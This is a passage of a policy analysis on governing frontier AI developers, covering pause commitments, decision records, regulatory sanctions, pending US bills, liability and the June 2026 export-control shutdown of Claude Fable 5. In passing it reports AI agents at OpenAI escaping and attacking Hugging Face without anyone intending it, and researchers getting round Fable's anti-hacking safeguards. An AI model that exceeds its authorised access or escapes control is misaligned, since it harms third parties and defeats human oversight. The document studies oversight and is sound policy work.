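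Anthropic could nevertheless afford a short pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79.4 billion more from the offering. If it left all the computing power it had to pay for unused for 11 days, as long as OpenAI's September pause, it would waste at most about $2.1 billion ($69.8 billion × 11/365), or 1 per cent of those funds. The true cost would be lower because Anthropic would still earn money from its existing models. A halt of a year or more would be harder to afford, because customers might leave for better models while Anthropic still had bills to pay.

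thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. That fear does not depend on a stock listing, and Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause nine months before it had any public shareholders. The listing does raise the personal stakes. Amodei's 245 million shares, a figure that includes some options, were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but employees with shares to sell have made no such collective promise, and in 2023 the employees decided the outcome at OpenAI.

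On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He made no exception for a close race. Taken literally, his message to investors restored roughly the commitment that Anthropic had removed from its policy in February. But he set no thresholds and named nobody who must act when a test goes badly.

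### Can managers exercise democratic control?

There is a strong case for letting managers stop a project, because they see the test results first, can interpret them, and can halt a training run the same afternoon. OpenAI paused its most capable models within days of the September escape, and no legislature could have acted that quickly. Unelected people, such as air-traffic controllers and food inspectors, also do much of the work of democratic government. Their decisions count as public control because elected bodies set their tasks and can change them.

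Managers of AI companies lack that connection to voters, who did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors. In Delaware, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its public purpose against profit, so the other people it affects cannot enforce that purpose in court. Fortune describes researchers' fear that even sincere guardians of a company's mission may hurt investors and still bring about the opposite of what they intended. The researchers name this danger after Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker whose independent directors chose their own successors and could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission.

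By Dahl's argument, managers have no special standing to decide how much risk strangers should bear, but that is no reason to reduce their power to stop a project. A wrongful halt usually wastes money and time, but other people can lift it later, whereas a release of weights is permanent. So there is a good case for letting managers stop a project on their own judgement, and for requiring someone answerable to the public to agree before they resume or release it. At present, companies decide both when to stop a project and when to resume or release it.

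### A named owner and a written challenge

People should be able to find out afterwards who made a decision and what they knew. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company write a record before it acts on any consequential decision. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company would later add what happened. The challenger's pay and promotion could not depend on the decision going through. An independent supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary that named the person who decided but not the challenger, so that junior staff could object safely.

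Had this record existed on 27 June, it would have named the person who let OpenAI's evaluation continue and included someone's written case for stopping it. The record would also have an entry for each agent, listing an owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows why objections must be put in writing and sent with the decision to whoever gives final approval. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Their managers overruled them, and a vice-president signed a recommendation to launch. NASA therefore had a document showing who was responsible for the recommendation, but it did not mention the engineers' objections, and the senior officials who gave the final approval never heard them. The shuttle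 broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

One drawback is that a named owner can become a scapegoat, or can refuse every risk to avoid blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the overcautious owner to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. They want reviews to judge a decision by what its owner knew at the time rather than by the outcome. That is the right standard, but reviewers will find it hard to follow after a disaster. Lawyers may also advise staff to write as little as possible, since a court could order the company to hand over its records.

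The paperwork seems manageable. If a model involved 300 consequential decisions and each challenge took two hours, the total would be 600 hours, or 15 weeks of work for one person at a company like Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees. Delay is the bigger problem, because staff make some of these decisions at night with an evaluation running. For those decisions, a company could require the employee to stop first and submit the written challenge only before restarting.

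### Structures that exist on paper

A company could adopt all of this without changing how it works. John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), an article based partly on research into American schools. Organisations depend on outsiders for money, customers and legal permission, so they set up the offices and procedures that outsiders expect of a respectable organisation, whether or not these help with the work. When a procedure gets in the way, it stays in the handbook while staff carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Decoupling need not involve deceit. Managers avoid inspecting the results too closely, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

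AI companies partly fit this description. They sell to governments and large firms that want reassurance, which a safety committee provides. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following year, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received it. Anthropic has at least published a figure for its own safety work, which took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. But if all the testing were ceremonial, it would be hard to explain why GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved.

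An outsider can look for decoupling by asking what a structure has changed. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how many decisions staff challenged, how many of those changed as a result, and how many projects were stopped. They consider the number of changed decisions more informative than the number of stops, since a well-run company may need few stops. A company that has never stopped a project could practice a shutdown in front of an independent observer and publish how long it took.

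Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, told AP in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded major changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. A yearly count of its interventions would reveal nothing about how the models work, though there may be good reasons to keep the discussions themselves private.

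## What governments can require and punish

Managers are more likely to stop a dangerous project if they expect a government to punish them for continuing. That expectation depends on which penalties the law allows and whether managers believe the government will impose them.

### A ladder of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe enforcement as something like a ladder. A regulator begins with questions and advice. If the company doesn't fix the problem, the regulator moves up to a formal warning, then an order, then a fine, and finally takes away its licence. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates.

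Ayres and Braithwaite start from the fact that companies have mixed motives. Some will comply once somebody explains the rule, but become defensive if they are punished straight away. Others comply only when it is profitable, and would exploit a regulator that only gave advice. The regulator usually can't tell in advance which kind a company is, but it finds out by starting gently and seeing how the company responds.

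Warnings and other light sanctions work only if companies believe the regulator might impose its heaviest one. Suppose that fixing a fault would cost a company $50 million and losing its licence would cost it $2 billion. The company should fix the fault after a warning if it thinks that ignoring the warning carries more than a 2.5 per cent chance (50/2,000) of losing its licence. So a regulator may rarely need its heaviest sanction. But if that sanction is so drastic that no regulator would ever impose it, it gives the company no reason to fix the fault.

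Robert Baldwin and Julia Black object in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that escalating enforcement one step at a time may be wrong for catastrophic risks, where a regulator may have to go straight to its strongest measures. A developer about to publish the weights of a dangerous model is such a case. Gradual escalation is better suited to a late incident report or a weak safety plan.

### Missing rungs at Credit Suisse

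FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, watched Credit Suisse closely for years before the bank collapsed in March 2023. According to its report, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022, recorded 382 points that needed action, and classed 113 of them as high or critical risk, but the failings kept recurring. FINMA could reprimand the bank, order changes and confiscate illegal profits, but it had no power to fine. It could also revoke the bank's licence, but closing a bank of that size might have set off a wider crisis, so Credit Suisse had little reason to fear losing it. Customers eventually withdrew their money, and the government arranged a sale to the bank's rival, UBS.

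FINMA afterwards asked for the power to fine banks, and for rules making named senior managers responsible for particular areas. The second request may matter more. American authorities had made Credit Suisse pay $2.6 billion in 2014 for helping clients evade tax, but the scandals continued. Shareholders paid, and the chief executive stayed in his job until the following year.

Frontier developers are becoming hard to close because shutting one down would cut off every hospital, bank and ministry that relies on its models. A threat to withdraw one model or suspend one training run is less severe but much more credible.

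### Powers over AI that already exist

The table lists existing arrangements roughly from the weakest sanction to the strongest.

| Body and source of power | Duty | Trigger | Heaviest sanction | Start | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, under its accord with companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | A company signs | None | September 2026 | Nothing to enforce |
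| California attorney general, under SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | A missing or false report, or a breach of the framework | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | The state's suit against OpenAI claims public nuisance and unfair competition |
| New York attorney general, under the RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
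| Federal Trade Commission, under consumer law | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | A misleading claim or harmful practice | An order to change, with fines mainly for breaking an earlier order or rule | Long-standing | An inquiry into several developers |
| California courts, under nuisance and unfair-competition law | Avoid endangering the public or misleading customers | A lawsuit | Court-ordered changes and surrender of profits | Long-standing | Suit filed on 16 November |
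| European Commission, under the AI Act | Document models; for the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks | A company places a model on the EU market | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | August 2026 | Powers four months old |

The European Union has the most complete range of enforcement powers. The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can open a dialogue with the company, demand documents, evaluate the model and require the company to reduce a risk. Its stronger powers are to fine the company and to order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses to hand over documents or give access for an evaluation risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main rules, so it has little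 to gain by refusing.

The Commission is less certain to use its strongest penalty, ordering a model off the market. European businesses would lose a model they use, and the United States might retaliate, since Donald Trump threatened tariffs in 2025 against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The companies know that the Commission could reasonably fear both outcomes.

American states cap fines at fixed sums. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $184 million a day, so one maximum fine equals less than eight minutes' revenue, and even fifty would cost it less than seven hours' revenue. These laws rely mostly on publicity. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Their closeness to existing practice probably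 explains both why they passed and why they seem to have changed so little. Illinois has gone slightly further, with a law that will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has policed deceptive conduct online since the mid-1990s. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can order the company to change its conduct. The inquiry's main value may therefore be the evidence it collects and an order that would allow the agency to seek fines for later violations.

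### What a fine of 3 per cent is worth

Three per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' turnover. For a company with turnover below €500 million a year, the €15 million maximum is higher.

A company considering whether to skip some tests and release a model a month early would compare the fine with the extra month's revenue. If the new model raises revenue by a fraction *g*, releasing it a month early brings in an extra *g*/12 of a year's revenue. If the company is sure to be fined 3 per cent of annual revenue, the extra revenue exceeds the fine when *g* is above 36 per cent. If it expects only a 50 per cent chance of being fined, the threshold falls to 18 per cent.

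Growth weakens the fine further, because the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year. If revenue has tripled since then, the fine is worth less than four days of current sales. Early release then pays in these cases:

| Chance of the maximum fine | Revenue steady: model must add more than | Revenue tripled: model must add more than |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 36% | 12% |
| One in two | 18% | 6% |
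| One in four | 9% | 3% |

For example, a company with steady revenue of $68 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in the third quarter, would face a maximum fine of about $2 billion. A model that increased the company's revenue by a fifth would bring in about $1.1 billion in the extra month. Financially, the company should wait if the fine is certain, but not if there is only an even chance of it.

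These figures overstate the gain because they don't subtract the cost of running the model, but they also leave out later sales to customers won during that month, who may stay for years. A company that believes the first to build some future system will dominate the industry won't be deterred by a penalty worth eleven days of sales. An order to withdraw the model would deter it more. Making the company give up what it earned from releasing early might also deter it more, because that penalty grows with the gain, but the penalty would have to exceed the gain if companies often escape detection.

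### The federal position in late 2026

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety. The main federal arrangement is the accord that Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP reports that the accord does not rule out later regulation, but Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". He also described the accord as morally binding, but regulators cannot enforce a moral commitment.

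Such a promise may still have some legal force. A company that publicly promises safeguards it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers, and California's suit accuses OpenAI of doing this. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise as little as possible, which may be one reason voluntary commitments are often vague.

The government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department, and its testing is voluntary. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. Anthropic took in $10 million about every 80 minutes in the third quarter. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used $400,000 in computing credits, so the centre's entire annual budget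 would cover the computing for about 25 such investigations, with no money left for salaries.

Providing more money would be one of the easier steps for the new Congress. Wiblin suggests attaching the funding to the annual defence bill or to the bills that keep the government open, which a president can hardly veto. A separate safety law would be harder to pass, because Trump could veto it.

The administration can act forcefully without Congress. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. But officials have published no test for when they will use this power, so companies can't plan around it, and the public can't easily tell whether officials used it for safety or for something else.

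### Whether federal law should override state law

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state rules "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not rules on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). State laws on companion chatbots would have stayed in force. However, the draft might have blocked state laws aimed at frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

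A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected. One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had earlier proposed a state law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

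Supporters of a single national law argue that a company shouldn't need separate legal advice for each of the fifty states to sell one product. This is a good argument about rules for hiring tools or chatbots, which could differ in every state. It is weaker for frontier models, whose developers can afford the legal advice. Only a few states have laws aimed at these developers, and California's and New York's overlap heavily.

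The two sides have moved closer. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would override state law only on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand even in those areas, though Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that by October the company was privately showing lawmakers a draft bill that would override some state laws. Anthropic's two positions are consistent only if its draft counts as a strong law. The draft would let companies pay their own evaluators, and the government could block a model only with a judge's order and only over an imminent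 risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

A federal minimum that states may exceed seems safer while nobody knows which rules work. Overriding state law would make more sense once a federal regulator had enforced rules at least as strict as the states' rules.

### The bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would place heavier duties on larger developers. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to report to the government. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The heaviest duty, continuous assessment by a licensed private body, would apply only to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The newsletter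 Amuse on X criticizes the bill in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* but describes these thresholds fairly.

The bill's most severe measure would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill offers fewer options between reporting requirements and suspension. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification and broadly supports the bill, asked for tools to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. As in the Swiss case, a regulator that can only read reports or declare an emergency will mostly read reports.

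The SAFE AI Act would fill part of the gap with civil penalties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of it on 19 November, while still seeking comments on the text. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, create a targeted emergency power, and leave states free to go further, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Kornbluh adds that government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use. The check before broad internal use is the most important difference from European law, because it would cover unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

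Senator Mark Kelly's framework deals with what the tests should measure. As Kornbluh describes it, federal technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI and set safeguards for each. The levels would reflect how far a system could help make weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks or escape human control. The idea comes partly from biosafety, where a laboratory must have certain equipment before it handles a given germ, and nobody has to show that an outbreak is imminent. Hazard levels would give a regulator a definite rule to enforce early. But AI researchers still disagree about how to measure loss of control, whereas microbiologists know a good deal about how germs spread. In six months the agencies may produce only a rough first version, which they would have to revise often.

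Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a bill that would forbid anyone to build or release superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

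Prison might deter executives who would treat a fine as a business expense. A threat to dissolve the company is less credible, because a government may fear the wider damage, as regulators did when they let Credit Suisse keep its licence after its 2014 guilty plea. Even if the company were dissolved, its staff could take what they know to another one.

The definition of superintelligence is a bigger difficulty. According to the summary, it includes a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would say current models already do. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria in the bill, including the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation. If that alone were enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would count as superintelligent. A court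 would want a much more exact definition before sending anyone to prison for 20 years.

### Limits on recursive self-improvement

Several proposals single out recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps build a more capable one. Kornbluh cites a finding by METR that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI does more of the work. If that continues, a rule that applies only at release will cover each model only after it has helped build its successor.

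Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require companies to disclose and audit the practice. Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models capable of it until federal safeguards exist, and Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, wants to ban it. Kornbluh says Sanders and Casar would also ban it. The summary of their bill doesn't name the practice, but Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar told journalists the bill targets it.

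Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks what a ban would cover. An engineer may use a coding agent to tidy up a training program, or an agent may run the experiments and choose the best result. Most people would allow the first, but there are many steps between tidying a program and running a research project, and companies take them gradually. Lorica is wary of new regulation, but he thinks it would be practical in principle to make laboratories evaluate an internal model before they use it to develop the next one. He is less convinced by proposals that a model spend three to nine months in public use first, because ordinary customers don't give it access to a laboratory's research tools, so their use may not reveal the relevant dangers.

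A limit on permissions might be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. The law could require a person to approve any change that an AI agent makes to training code and any large training run that it starts. An inspector could check this against access logs. But staff might approve hundreds of changes a day without reading them, in which case the rule would slow the work slightly without protecting anyone. The inspector would therefore also have to check how long each approval took and how often staff refused.

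A strict limit would also make safety work harder, since the same systems can help with testing and finding security flaws. That is a reason to prefer checks on particular uses to a total ban, at least until someone can define what the ban covers.

### A specialist agency or an industry body

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue for a new expert agency. They say the United States has applied old laws to new technology for decades, and that each workaround makes the next one harder. Most current proposals for regulating AI assume a public body with deep technical and legal skill, but no such body exists. The agency they propose would also cover competition and data protection, because AI companies depend on the cloud services and data of firms that Congress never properly regulated. An agency this broad is a sensible long-term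 aim, but a narrower one could start sooner and would face fewer opponents.

The best argument for an agency is that it would see every developer, have a record of earlier incidents and be able to use the whole ladder. The strongest objection is that it might not find the staff. Kornbluh estimates that Anthropic's share listing gave hundreds of employees more than $100 million each, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops below $200,000 a year. An agency short of examiners is slow, and if companies need its approval, the delay alone can keep a small competitor out of the market. Amuse on X compares this to a city where a shortage of qualified bridge inspectors works like a ban, because there are only three and the wait for each is nine months.

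Kornbluh suggests a partial solution to delay by the agency itself. Congress could write default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses a deadline, as it did for hazardous waste in 1984. Companies that would normally benefit from delay would then have a reason to want the agency to finish its rules. This would speed up rulemaking but wouldn't shorten the queue of models awaiting review.

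In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead proposed an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Such a body charges its members fees, so it can pay higher salaries than a government department, and it can employ people who have done the work they inspect.

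Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because federal law and a public regulator back it. It enforces statutes passed by Congress, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. Even so, the campaign group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms and could lose any one of them without putting its funding at risk. If five frontier developers shared the cost of a similar body equally, each would pay a fifth of its budget, and an inspector would hesitate to offend any of them. An industry body could still usefully write technical standards and test models, provided a public regulator could overrule it and the companies couldn't leave.

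### The case against new regulation

Lorica would by default apply existing law to AI within each industry. Medical regulators already understand medical devices, and banking regulators understand lending. They can judge the harm a system does in use without defining a frontier model or predicting what one may become. New rules are sure to impose costs, but their benefits are uncertain, and the rules may protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Amuse on X cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the FRONTIER Act, which is at least consistent with that worry. Trump objects that regulation could slow an industry he sees as vital to global competition and the stock market.

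This is a strong case for leaving most AI applications alone, but it doesn't address what happened in July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not diagnosing patients or approving loans, so no industry's regulator was responsible for them. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and by all public accounts nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. Lorica himself accepts specific security requirements for training, monitoring for unauthorised agents and mandatory reports of serious internal incidents. Because he is a sceptic who thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low, those three measures are probably the least controversial place for Congress to start.

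Whether rules favour large companies, as some fear, depends on whom they cover. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duty applies only to companies that have spent $10 billion on AI development in three years, which excludes any ordinary start-up.

### Liability through the courts

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company knowingly built and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices, and make it give up profits from the risky conduct. He calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI says that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it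 out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

The suit needed no new statute, and it can cover conduct that no legislator foresaw. A court can also force a reluctant company to produce evidence. Bonta's office opened its investigation in September and served a subpoena that month. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoena as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages.

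California has a financial reason to go easy on AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state's elected attorney general sued OpenAI anyway, which suggests that the state's threats are credible.

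But Bonta filed the suit 128 days after the attack began, and a judgment could take years. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argues that lawsuits work well when companies know more about the risk than any regulator, when victims can identify who harmed them and sue, and when the company can pay for all the harm it may cause. Regulation is better when victims can't sue or the company can't pay.

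The first condition favours liability for AI, since developers know their models best. The second held for Hugging Face only after OpenAI identified itself. Lorica points out that it is also difficult to tell a fault in a model from a mistake by the business using it, although in July OpenAI was both the developer and the user. The third condition fails in the worst cases, where the damage would exceed what a developer could pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, less than a tenth of that. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate harms, but insurers have almost no past losses on which to base prices.

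Some pending bills would make lawsuits easier. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries, and two other bills would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Kornbluh suggests that Congress could combine regulation and lawsuits by treating a breach of safety rules as evidence of negligence. Victims would then have less to prove, and the rules would have some force even if the regulator didn't enforce them.

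### Public ownership

A government that owned the frontier developers could set their goals directly instead of trying to influence them through penalties. It would have no shareholders to satisfy, and it could end the race between American companies by merging their projects. As a precedent, the federal government owned the country's fissile material and nearly all the facilities that produced it under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Congress did not allow private companies to own reactors under licence until 1954.

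However, the American government built the nuclear industry itself, whereas it would have to buy the AI industry. The Constitution requires fair payment for property the state takes, and Anthropic alone would cost about $1.5 trillion at its listing price. Researchers could leave for other countries. The race with China would go on, perhaps faster, since a rival government would own the projects. The same officials would run the projects and judge whether they were safe, and a state that wants a military advantage may rush development at least as much as shareholders would.

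Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes to give the public much of an owner's authority over AI companies without having to buy them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that would require every AI company to have a federal charter, renewed every ten years. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. Boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

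A charter would create a licence that a regulator could revoke, which American law now lacks. But the framework doesn't define an AI company, and a vote in Congress is a poor way to judge technical safety. Ten years is also a very long time in this industry. A separate permit for each large training run would be easier to refuse, because the company could keep selling its existing models while it fixed the problem.

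## Emergency orders to shut down a model

Fines, licences and lawsuits take months, but a government that thinks a model on the market is dangerous may want it offline the same day. The United States forced a frontier model offline in June 2026. Congress had passed no law for such a case, so officials used an export law.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A sister model, Mythos 5, had weaker safeguards and restricted access. Within days, researchers reportedly working for Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Amazon took its concern to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already following Mythos because large banks planned to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

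According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the order came at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. A letter from the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off worldwide, which the order had not required.

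On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign staff and Anthropic's, but Fable stayed offline. According to CNA, he lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

### Whether using a model is an export

The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can notify a company through an "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

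The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is a poor basis for the order, which applied equally to Canadians and Russians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

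It is also doubtful that anything was exported. Fable users send text over the internet and get text back, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, apparently believing existing law did not cover it.

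The government's best reply is probably that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that the export rules don't treat showing a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government, because export law covers information needed to develop controlled items, and a model's answer might be such information if it helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. This would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the fact in dispute.

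A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted it a week later, which gave the court less reason to decide whether the order was lawful and left officials free to use the same legal theory again.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown that it could get past Fable's safeguards, and he called the result a working cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an anonymous White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

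If this account is accurate, the company had the first chance to act, and the government stepped in only when the company declined. The government also had a good reason to act quickly and secretly, because hostile hackers would have learned of the weakness from a public consultation months before anyone had to fix it. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal theory, accepts that public information about the models gave the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

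Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow gap that exposed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about these and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If they were right, taking Fable offline deprived defenders of a useful tool while doing little to hinder attackers.

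Nobody has published the evidence that would settle this, and both sides had other motives. Anthropic had a new product to sell. The administration was in court with the company over the Pentagon's decision in March to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. That looks like favouritism, though officials could answer that only Fable's safeguards had failed a demonstration.

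### Who checked the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had no interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred them to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, so Congress did not learn what the government had found.

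Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies now arrive as private letters to individual companies. The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this kind of government "presidential regulation", in which a president and his closest officials regulate companies directly under broad powers over trade or national security. They can act much faster than an agency writing rules, with far less procedure to restrain them. The Export Control Reform Act makes this easier because it exempts decisions made under it from most of the law that requires agencies to consult the public and lets people challenge agency decisions in court.

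Lutnick's terms for lifting the order raise the same problem. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. These promises are reasonable, but the two sides negotiated them in private, and the Atlantic Council article notes that the next company has no guidance on what would satisfy the government. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no statute requires developers to get approval for a model.

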